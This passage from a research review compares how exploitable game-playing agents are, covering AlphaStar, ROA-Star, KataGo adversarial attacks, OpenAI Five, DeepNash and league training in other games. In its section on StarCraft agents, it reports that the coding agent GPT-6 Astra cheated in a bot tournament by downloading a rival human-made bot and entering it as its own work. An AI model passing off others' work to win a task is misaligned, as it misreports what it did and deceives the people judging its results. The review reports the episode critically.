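which is 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they have almost nothing in common. ROA-Star's exploiters scored 0.229 and the rebuilt AlphaStar's 0.002. The determinant tends to shrink as more exploiters enter the comparison, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret, but ROA-Star's exploiters also used types of strategy that the other league lacked, such as attacks from hidden buildings.

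According to the ROA-Star paper, the system's main agent always had evenly matched opponents in its league, while the rebuilt AlphaStar's main agent did not. This follows partly from the design, since an exploitative exploiter begins as a copy of the main agent and should win about half its games against it before finding any flaw. The explorative exploiters are a fairer test of the ability to find flaws because they start from human play.

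Both kinds of exploiter also depend on *z*, which does not record where a player places buildings. If the main agent defends well against one layout of a cannon rush and badly against another, nothing in the league directs an exploiter towards the second. ROA-Star's plans all come from human replays, so directed exploiters may still miss strategies that humans rarely use.

Exploiters that train faster could help by completing more searches in the same time. Bairamian and colleagues tested this idea in a small league for *For Honor*, a Ubisoft sword-fighting game. Their exploiter learns partly from the main agent's own value estimates, and it counted as finished when it beat the current main agent in 85% of duels. In 100 hours, their league produced 16 finished exploiters, compared with 13 when ordinary exploiters learned only from wins and losses.

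After 24-hour runs, the researchers compared the best main agent from each of four leagues. The agent trained with their exploiters won 80% of its duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters, and 66% and 70% against two trained with other custom rewards. They chose the best of three runs for each league and tested the agents only against one another. They did not try the method in StarCraft II, where an exploiter may need to learn a long build order before the main agent's estimates can guide it.

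### Weak scouting and slow reactions

Training against a league of varied exploiters can't teach an agent to counter a strategy it never recognises. From AlphaStar's published replays, Huang and colleagues concluded that it rarely scouted effectively and had little information about what its opponent was doing. They blame this for its losses to cannon rushes, but do not report how often it scouted or how often scouting would have changed the result.

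ROA-Star has a separate network that predicts the opponent's strategy from everything the agent has observed of their units, buildings and technology. The network predicts how many of each unit and building the opponent has, which technologies they are researching, and whether important buildings are outside their base. It passes a compressed version of these predictions to the policy.

The researchers trained this network for half a day on human replays, which contain the correct answers. They scored some of its predictions by average precision, which is 1 if the network ranks every true case above every false one. The network scored 0.73 on research in progress and 0.75 on hidden buildings. Both are hard to predict from what a player can see, and knowing about research is most useful before its effects appear on the battlefield, while there is still time to respond.

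A second change rewards scouting directly, which AlphaStar's reward did not do. ROA-Star measures the prediction network's error at time *t* by its cross-entropy,

H(*t*) = −Σ *yᵢ* log *Pᵢ*,

where *yᵢ* is 1 for each true answer and 0 otherwise, and *Pᵢ* is the probability the network gave that answer. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives

scouting reward = max(H(*t*) − H(*t*ₘᵢₙ), 0),

where *t*ₘᵢₙ is the moment in the next 30 seconds when the error is lowest.

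Suppose the opponent has secretly built a Dark Shrine, which unlocks invisible soldiers called Dark Templars, and the network gives this a probability of 10%. The error from that prediction is 2.30. If a scout then spots the building and the probability rises to 80%, the error falls to 0.22 and the agent receives a reward of 2.08. The agent gets no reward for scouting empty ground. It isn't penalized when the error increases, because the opponent's strategy becomes harder to predict as a game goes on.

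The researchers added both changes to the rebuilt AlphaStar and trained it for five days. They tested it and a version without the changes against four opponents that each followed a fixed strategy.

| Opponent's strategy | Rebuilt AlphaStar | With prediction and scouting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Void Ray attack | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Templars, with a hidden Dark Shrine | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers, probably with Blink | 22% | 52% |
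| Disruptor attack | 48% | 58% |

Blink lets Stalkers teleport a short distance, so they can jump past defences or escape when damaged. The 30-point improvement against them is far too large to be luck. The other gains are less certain. The researchers usually played 100 games, and if each figure comes from that many, two equally good agents would often differ by six points.

The version with prediction was also more likely to open with a Robotics Facility, which produces strong ground units, against Blink Stalkers. Against Dark Templars, it built more Photon Cannons, which can detect invisible units. In 2,000 games between the two versions, the one with prediction found new enemy buildings much sooner. Weak scouting therefore contributed to the rebuilt AlphaStar's problems, at least against some strategies.

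Huang and colleagues trained the prediction network on human replays, then kept it fixed during league training to preserve what it had learned about human strategies. It may therefore predict poorly when an opponent plays a strategy that humans rarely use. The researchers say that the effect of variety in the replays needs more study.

### Comparing the causes

The researchers did five-day runs with different combinations of ROA-Star's changes, which allow a rough comparison. They played all the resulting main agents against one another and recorded each one's lowest win rate against any of the others.

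| League | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters that follow random plans | 12% |
| With prediction and scouting reward | 19% |
| With directed exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with directed exploiters, prediction and scouting reward | 50% |

Giving exploiters random plans adds undirected variety and raises the lowest win rate from 6% to 12%. Choosing the plans according to the main agent's record, and teaching the rare ones properly, raises it to 21%. Better scouting helps about as much as these directed exploiters. Combining the two raises the lowest win rate above the 34% that their separate gains would add up to.

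Training against many strategies and scouting well should plausibly work better together, because an agent that does both can learn several responses and pick the right one. If it can't tell the strategies apart, it has to settle for a compromise that handles all of them moderately well. If it scouts well but has met only a few strategies, it has no good responses to choose from.

Still, the lowest win rate measures general strength as well as exploitability. ROA-Star's main agent was the strongest in the test, so the rebuilt AlphaStar's 6% may be its result against that agent. A beginner playing a professional would also have a very low win rate, even if the professional had found no particular flaw. The experiment also seems to have used one training run per league, so the order of the middle three rows could change in a repeat.

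In a longer comparison, ROA-Star and the rebuilt AlphaStar each trained for ten days. Each main agent played 100 games against every saved model from both leagues.

| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| RPP | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The averages differ by 14 percentage points and the lowest win rates by 43, so reporting only the averages would have missed most of the difference. ROA-Star's 44% is more impressive than it may look, because the opponents included exploiters from the other league, which its main agent had never met in training. The two RPP figures add up to 1 because they describe the same contest from opposite sides.

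But the comparison has the same limitation as AlphaStar's internal measures, since every opponent came from one of the two leagues. None of them trained specifically against the finished ROA-Star agent, which could do worse than 44% against an opponent that did. Huang and colleagues also don't identify the opponent that held the rebuilt AlphaStar to 1%. The result mainly shows a difference in strength if that opponent was ROA-Star's main agent, but is much better evidence of an exploitable flaw if it was a specialist that loses to most other models.

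The rebuilt AlphaStar also had a narrower task and much less training than DeepMind's original. It played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, Kairos Junction. It trained for ten days, or roughly 9 × 10⁹ steps, about 5% of what each of DeepMind's main agents received. ROA-Star reset each main exploiter after at most 4 × 10⁸ steps, a tenth of DeepMind's limit, and the rebuilt AlphaStar apparently did the same. Short runs weaken undirected exploiters most, because they have to find a strategy before they can refine it. The results therefore show that directed exploiters are much better when training is short. DeepMind's exploiters had more time to search, so directed exploiters might have had a smaller advantage over them.

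Among the explanations tested so far, undirected exploiters and poor scouting have the best support. More variety helps, but TStarBot-X and SCC achieved it largely by directing exploiters towards particular strategies, so their results don't separate the effect of variety from that of directed exploiters. No experiment has tested whether better exploiters or scouting would stop AlphaStar from repeating mistakes against a threat it has already seen, as it did with MaNa's Warp Prism.

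### Sixty games against professionals

The strongest evidence for ROA-Star comes from games against people who had time to study it. After it had trained in a league for 50 days, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th among the world's Protoss professionals, each played it 20 times. They played ten games on one day and ten a week later, and could watch replays during the breaks. The researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses in different ways.

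This is a better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's 90 anonymous games on Battle.net. ROA-Star acted at most once every 130 milliseconds, approximately, and averaged fewer than 240 actions per minute, with peaks below 800.

| Opponent | ROA-Star's wins | Losses | Most games it can have won after the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 10 | 10 | 7 of 15 |
| Cyan | 12 | 8 | 9 of 15 |
| MacSed | 10 | 10 | 7 of 15 |

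The last column is based on ROA-Star winning the opening best-of-five against every player, which means it won at least three of the first five games each time. It therefore won at most seven of the remaining 15 games (47%) in each of the two drawn series.

Huang and colleagues report that the agent's win rate fell as the players learned more about it. They argue that a final win rate of at least 50% shows that the players "didn't find a winning strategy that can continuously defeat it". But that rate includes the early games, before the players knew the agent. Jieshi and MacSed each won more than half of their later games, as one would expect if they had found something useful.

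Fifteen games are too few to settle the matter, since the agent's seven wins are compatible with a true win rate from 25% to 70%. Taken at face value, eight wins and seven losses give the professional an average score of 0.07 per game, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. This average is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. It is close to zero, and much lower than one would expect if the agent always fell for the same trick.

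When a player experiments, their overall win rate may also hide a serious weakness in the agent. Suppose a professional tries five strategies, three times each. One wins 90% of the time and the other four each win 45%. The professional's overall win rate is 54%, or about eight games in 15, which matches the later results of the drawn series, but anyone who used only the best strategy would win 90% of their games.

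The players' pay makes this less likely for two of them. Jieshi and MacSed chose to receive 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss, so they had a reason to repeat a strategy that worked. Cyan chose a flat 100 yuan per game and won the fewest games. A fixed fee gives a player more freedom to experiment, but one player is not enough to show that the payment mattered. Recording results for each strategy, then having every player repeat their best one in a further session, would have tested the robustness claim much more directly.

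The agent also played two best-of-three matches against herO, then ranked second among Protoss professionals. It won the first 2–0 and lost the second 2–1. This is the same pattern on a smaller scale, but five games are too few to show whether herO had learned how to beat it.

ROA-Star won 32 of its 60 games (53%) against the three other professionals, so "competitive with top professionals" would describe it better than the researchers' term, "superhuman". Even that description applies only to one match-up on one map. ROA-Star seems considerably harder to exploit than the AlphaStar prototype that lost to MaNa in January 2019. But no opponent on record has studied AlphaStar's final version as these players studied ROA-Star, so how much more robust ROA-Star is than that version can't be determined from the human results.

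### StarCraft II agents in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no report of a StarCraft II program beating the world's best professionals over a long series under human-like limits. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) still presents AlphaStar as the landmark result for the game. Much recent work uses large language models, which play in two quite different ways.

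Some systems use a language model during the game. The model produces plans from a description of the situation, and other software turns the plans into orders. These systems mostly play against StarCraft II's built-in opponents. The hardest of these that does not cheat is level 7, also called Elite.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, used one model to plan, one to turn the plan into orders, and others to check for mistakes. They then trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on good decisions from games the system had won. This raised its win rate against level 6 from 55% to 72%, and its win rate against level 7 was 73%. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tested a system with an added memory over 40 games at levels 5 and 6.

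*JEV-Star* (2026) paired a fast controller with plans from OpenAI's GPT-6. The combined system won all four of its completed games against opponents that did not cheat, including two at level 7. Without the language model, the controller failed to win within 20 minutes. The combined system lost its one game at level 8, where the opponent has extra vision. Five minutes into that game, the system's army was worth 900 resources and the opponent's was worth 1,525.

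For comparison, DeepMind's supervised Protoss agent won 96% of its games against Elite before any reinforcement learning. Beating Elite is an achievement for a general-purpose language model, but this is far below the level of play at which AlphaStar's weaknesses were hard to find.

In the second approach, a language model writes a complete program, which then plays without the model. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents the game's raw interface and an empty file, with no example program and no stated deadline. The agents wrote and tested their own bots. The researchers then ran each finished bot on 16 maps and starting conditions that its agent had no access to.

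The bots improved rapidly from one model to the next. At Elite, bots by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, while those by its successor, Claude Fable 5, won 59% on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three bots, which won 12, 16 and 16 of their 16 games each. At the hardest setting, where the built-in opponent cheats with both vision and resources, Fable 5's bots won no games and Astra's won 16, 5 and 12. SCC had won at least 96% of its games at that setting, compared with between 8% and 38% for its earlier supervised version. The best program by a coding agent can therefore match a league-trained agent against the built-in opponents, although nobody has tested these bots against humans.

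Coding agents can also find the cause of a flaw in a bot's code and fix it directly, which league training can't do. In one session, a bot won a game only shortly before the time limit. The agent replayed the game with extra logging and found that the bot's army was wandering around the map because it had no record of where the enemy's remaining buildings were. The agent wrote a systematic search, which cut the length of that game by 67%. In a league, an exploiter would have to punish the wandering often enough for reinforcement learning to change it.

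But the agents still shaped their bots around the opponents they tested them on. The best bot that Astra developed at the hardest setting won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. The bots it developed against Elite won at most one game in six at the hardest setting, even though two of them had perfect scores against Elite. The opponent at the hardest setting gets extra resources, so these bots may have been too weak rather than exploitable. Either way, a perfect score against one opponent was a poor guide to how a bot would do against another.

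GPT-6 Astra also got around the task in a bot tournament called StarSkirmish. Qué!'s *La IA de OpenAI hace trampas en StarCraft* (2026) reports that it downloaded a rival bot, Stardust, and had that bot play in its place. Lane's *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (2026) likewise reports that it took a human-made bot. Stardust plays the original StarCraft, so the episode is not evidence about StarCraft II. It does mean a tournament result for an AI-written bot is informative only if someone has checked where the code came from.

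## Robustness in other games: league training and its alternatives

The later StarCraft II systems share so much of AlphaStar's design that they can't show whether its weaknesses come from the game, from league training or from reinforcement learning in general. Other games help to separate these causes. In Go, both players see the whole board and take turns. The strongest open Go program trained without a league, yet it had a flaw that human players could learn to exploit.

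### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. They capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the winner is whoever controls more of the board. KataGo, the strongest openly available program, learned by self-play. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses both to search ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

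In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker could make only legal moves, but it could query KataGo's network on any position and so predict KataGo's replies in its own search. It started from random play and first faced early versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as it began to win.

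The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a much more serious flaw. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win, often until one move before the capture. The attack also worked without the passing rule.

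| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so there is a strong cycle even at superhuman skill. This counts against the idea that cycles become rare near the top of a game, although KataGo may still be far from perfect play.

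One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. KataGo had been through a far longer test than AlphaStar's 90 anonymous games on Battle.net. It had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited this flaw before.

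The computing power used to find the attacks gives a rough idea of what AlphaStar's exploiters could have missed. The passing trick took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the ring attack took 14%. A main exploiter's full run, 22 hours on 32 TPUs, used about 0.17% of the league's total. By that measure, one run might find a flaw like the passing trick, but a flaw like the ring attack would need about 80 runs' worth of uninterrupted training. The exploiters could have needed much less than this, because they started from human play, while the Go attacker started from scratch.

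### Repairing one attack at a time

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. Soon afterward, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. A new version of the attacker, trained further, used a slightly different ring and won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

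Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest frozen attacker and the rest against itself. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that relying on local patterns might cause the flaw.

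| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the table won 4% of its games at 4,096 visits. However, it had used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, and 512 visits is still enough for superhuman play.

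Tseng and colleagues also found a flaw unrelated to rings in the December 2023 version. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attacker that exploited this flaw won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

The nine-round experiment resembles a league with one main agent and one main exploiter. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games against all the earlier attackers it had faced, but it still lost to new ones. To a human, the new attackers' rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to stop. AlphaStar's loss to an unusual cannon rush looks similar, because it had learned a defence that failed when its opponent arranged the buildings differently.

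Each Go attacker continued from the previous one, and all nine used some kind of ring. AlphaStar instead reset its main exploiters to human play after every run, which should have produced more varied attacks. The Go result is therefore strong evidence against repeating one kind of attack and repair, but weaker evidence against a league with diverse exploiters. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, and name policy-space response oracles and DeepNash as possible alternatives. In their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

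### OpenAI Five in public

Dota 2 is closer to StarCraft II. Two teams of five play in real time under a fog of war, with each player controlling one hero, and try to destroy the main building in the enemy base. OpenAI Five controlled a whole team with five copies of one network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. Its training used no exploiters but varied the heroes and their equipment to expose it to more situations.

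In 2017, players at a tournament tried to beat an earlier OpenAI bot, which played one-on-one Dota, by any means they could find. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes repeatable tricks for beating it that emerged from over 1,000 games. In one, a player kept luring the computer-controlled soldiers away from their path until dozens were following, a situation very different from the bot's training games.

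OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. From 18 to 21 April, anyone could play it online, and OpenAI invited the community to help find out how exploitable it was. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, some right after choosing heroes. Excluding the abandoned games, its win rate was 99.0%.

Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams won at least once. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that one team won ten games. The other 28 teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team won its ten games in a row by consistently *split-pushing*, or attacking different parts of the map while avoiding a decisive team fight. Ten straight wins against an opponent that wins 99% of its games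 are very unlikely to be luck.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". The ten wins are consistent with this, because split-pushing takes coordination and skill. Still, the best team's results are more informative about exploitability than the average result. The team's method also resembles the one MaNa used to beat AlphaStar's prototype, when a threat in one place kept the agent from using its army well elsewhere.

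OpenAI Five's public games were a much better search for exploits than AlphaStar's anonymous games, because players knew their opponent and could return with a plan. However, the event lasted only four days and allowed only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. The high win rate shows that a system can resist most human opponents without a league, but not how OpenAI Five would have fared against an attacker trained for weeks.

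### Aiming at an equilibrium

League training is meant to find an agent's flaws and train them away. Another approach changes the learning rule so that self-play settles on an equilibrium instead of circling around it. DeepMind took this approach with DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, in which each player has 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

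Their method is *regularised Nash dynamics*. Each player has a policy π and a fixed *reference policy* ρ. If players A and B choose actions *a* and *b*, A's modified reward is

*r*_A − η log[π_A(*a*)/ρ_A(*a*)] + η log[π_B(*b*)/ρ_B(*b*)],

where *r*_A is the ordinary reward and η is a positive number. A player pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than the reference does, and the opponent receives that amount, so the game remains zero-sum. Training repeats three steps:

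1. Fix a reference policy for each player.
2. Train both players on the modified reward until their policies settle.
3. Use the resulting policies as the new references.

In rock-paper-scissors, where ordinary self-play cycles, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference, so the policy spirals inwards and stops. At that point, each option's probability is proportional to ρ(*a*) exp(*u*(*a*)/η), where *u*(*a*) is the average payoff of *a* against the policy. The stopping point is usually not an equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty still affects it. Repeatedly moving the reference to the stopping point and starting again gradually removes this bias.

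Suppose both players start with a reference that chooses rock half the time, and η is 0.2. Solving the modified game exactly in each round gives these policies:

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 35.0% | 36.6% | 28.4% | 0.066 |
| 2 | 32.0% | 34.9% | 33.0% | 0.029 |
| 3 | 32.9% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 0.005 |

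Here the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium, whereas in fictitious play only the average of past choices does. That would suit a system like AlphaStar, which competed with a single network for each race.

AlphaStar's KL penalty also used a reference policy, but the reference was fixed: it was always the supervised policy. In regularised Nash dynamics the reference changes during training, so the final policy need not resemble the first one.

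DeepNash approximated these steps with a neural network, starting from random play and learning without human games or search. The convergence theory assumes exact solutions, which a neural network can only approximate in a game as large as Stratego. DeepNash won 84% of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website and reached the site's top three. As with AlphaStar on Battle.net, these games measured strength against human opponents rather than exploitability.

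### Simpler self-play in hidden-information games

In 2025, two further results suggested that self-play can work well in such games without a population of opponents. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph and colleagues compared standard policy-gradient algorithms, which directly raise the probability of successful actions, with methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation. They used games small enough that they could calculate exploitability exactly, including a version of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. Over thousands of training runs, the more specialised methods did not outperform the standard ones.

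This weakens the case that hidden information alone requires a league. The standard algorithms were also regularised, since they rewarded policies for staying somewhat random, which has a similar effect to penalising them for moving away from a uniformly random policy. The comparison did not include AlphaStar's exploiters or any game close to the size of StarCraft II.

In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota and colleagues combined self-play with search during the game to build an AI that plays well above the level of the best humans. It cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier work on Stratego had cost millions and had not matched the top humans. A search in Stratego has to consider many possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, because the best move may depend on which arrangement is real.

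These methods are much simpler than AlphaStar's league, which had 12 learning agents and almost 900 frozen players. Regularised self-play can work with one learning network and a reference. But the strength of the penalty has to be set correctly, and the training games still have to include the situations that matter.

That last condition is harder to meet in StarCraft II, because a policy with some randomness is still unlikely to carry out a long plan by chance. If a cannon rush took 20 steps and a policy chose each with a probability of 10%, it would complete the rush once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. An exploiter that starts from human play and trains for one purpose can learn such a plan, while a single network playing itself may never encounter it.

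### A test of leagues in Street Fighter

Ding (2026) reports a direct test of league-trained agents in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis. The experiments used *FightLadder* (2024), a research platform for fighting games, in which two agents played Street Fighter II in real time, both as the character Ryu. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. All the population-based methods started from an agent trained without human replays against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

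After training, Ding froze the highest-rated agents from each method and trained a new attacker against each one until the attacker stopped improving. The attackers beat the league's agents 94% of the time, but they also beat the agents from all the other methods.

| Training method | Best Elo (left / right) | Attacker's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning against each other | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
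| The same, with one learning more slowly | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in opponent only | not reported | 99% / 99% |

The league's best agents were rated hundreds of points above those from plain two-agent learning and trained for about 14 times as many steps, but were about as easy to exploit. Ding sees some benefit from league training because the agent trained only against the built-in opponent did worse. But the difference is five percentage points, with three training runs per method, and independent learning did about as well as the league.

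Even so, the 94% win rate is weak evidence of what a larger league could achieve. The game's own scripted opponents beat most of the trained agents, so these were not superhuman players with a single weakness. Human testers could beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. The win rates are also so close to 100% that they may hide differences in how long each attacker needed to learn. A curve of win rate against training time would have shown whether the league made attacks require more training, as the defences did in Go.

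### Practising against outsiders

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) used the two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck, to test how the choice of opponents affects a league. Each training run played 1.25 million games and added a frozen copy of the agent to the league every 10,000 games. The league also contained fixed opponents, such as earlier agents trained with other algorithms, a rule-based program and a random player.

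As copies accumulate, they can crowd out the fixed opponents. One set of runs therefore drew at least 40% of its opponents from the fixed group, but otherwise used the same method as a set of runs without that minimum. The table also includes the method that did best inside the league, which used a different set of teachers and fixed opponents.

| | No minimum | 40% minimum | Best inside the league |
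|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank among 20 trained agents | 14.0 | 17.7 | 5.4 |
| Games lost to two language models | 14.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Wins against the random player | 89.7% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Wins against the rule-based program | 95.4% | 97.3% | 93.2% |

More practice against fixed opponents halved the agents' losses to the language models but slightly lowered their rank among other trained agents. A league rating can therefore be a poor guide to results against opponents outside the league. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning moves an agent towards a best response to the opponents it trains against.

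Only the two language models were new opponents, because the random player and the rule-based program were already in the league. The language models were also weak, winning 50% and 66% of their games against the random player. Their losses show that the agents trained with the minimum were better at beating poor players, but are much weaker evidence of whether a strong opponent could exploit those agents. Ananda Kumar used one random seed per recipe, so another run might change the ranks.

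The study also found that, among the 20 highest-rated agents, 15% of all groups of three formed a cycle in which each agent beat the next. An agent could therefore win more games overall than another and still beat fewer opponents.

### Safety and exploitation

Beating weak players by a wide margin and being hard to exploit are different aims, and they can conflict. Against the earlier rock-paper-scissors player who chose rock half the time, for example, always playing paper earns ¼ per game, while the equilibrium policy only breaks even. Now suppose a player chooses paper with probability *w* and otherwise follows the equilibrium. Then

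gain against this opponent = *w*/4, and

exploitability = *w*.

An opponent who notices the habit can switch to scissors and win *w* per game, four times what the player was gaining. If the opponent switches in a share *q* of games, the player's average gain is *w*[(1 − *q*)/4 − *q*], which is positive only if *q* is below one fifth. How much the player should exploit the opponent therefore depends on how likely the opponent is to adapt.

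Memory can improve this trade-off, because a player can start safely and deviate only after seeing evidence of a weakness. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) tested the idea in Kuhn and Leduc poker, two small games for which researchers can calculate equilibrium strategies. Their agent reads a record of previous hands against the same opponent. It trained against a league of its best versions, a store of older ones, and simple programs with obvious faults, such as betting almost every time or folding whenever possible.

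The researchers then measured how much the record contributed by hiding it from the same trained agent. The table gives average winnings per hand in big blinds, the standard unit of betting.

| | Weak opponents from training | New weak opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, with past hands | +1.10 | +1.16 |
| Leduc, past hands hidden | +0.54 | +0.52 |
| Kuhn, with past hands | +0.38 | +0.10 |
| Kuhn, past hands hidden | +0.09 | +0.03 |

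In Leduc, the record of past hands roughly doubled the agent's winnings, even against opponents it had never faced. The agent nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy, and Murgoci and colleagues take this as evidence that exploiting weak players had not made it much weaker.

That guarantee is weaker than it seems. Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, though anyone can exploit it. A good result against an equilibrium player rules out many plain mistakes but does not bound exploitability. The weak opponents also never changed their play in response to the agent. One switched between two styles, but it did so every 50 hands regardless of how the agent played. A more demanding opponent would bet wildly until the agent adjusted, then change its play to exploit the adjustment.

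AlphaStar could adapt within a game by scouting, but it had no record of earlier games against the same person. A poker session can last hundreds of hands, but a StarCraft II match may last only three or five games, which leaves little time to learn an opponent's habits. A professional can study replays before the match.

### Real-time play

Several of these findings do not depend on the game being turn-based or the agent using search. Go, Dota 2 and Street Fighter II differ greatly, but in all three, opponents found ways to beat strong or highly rated agents repeatedly. This happened whether agents trained through self-play, against mixtures of past versions or in leagues. AlphaStar's weaknesses are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to StarCraft II or to its league, although some of the forms they took, such as chasing a Warp Prism back and forth, are specific to the game.

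Search is much harder to carry over from Go to StarCraft II. It reduced the success of every major attack on KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and AlphaStar acted about every 370 milliseconds. To look ahead, AlphaStar would also have had to simulate thousands of small actions and guess what lay under the fog of war. It had to rely on its network alone, without search, and KataGo lost every game to the ring attack when it played that way.

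Regularised learning does not require a turn-based game. The penalty applies to action probabilities, which AlphaStar's network already produced, and one-on-one StarCraft II is zero-sum. The difficulty is exploration, so a sensible experiment would start from AlphaStar's supervised policy, update the reference policy during training, and compare the result with an otherwise identical agent whose reference policy stayed fixed. Researchers could then test both agents against opponents trained to beat them, including some that start from unusual strategies.

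Real-time play also affects who can use an exploit. A Go player has time to copy the ring attack from a recording, but in Dota 2, five people had to coordinate their split-pushing. In StarCraft II, MaNa's transport and the awkwardly placed cannon did not require exceptional speed. Other attacks may need unit control that few humans have, so a trained attacker could find weaknesses that no person can use.
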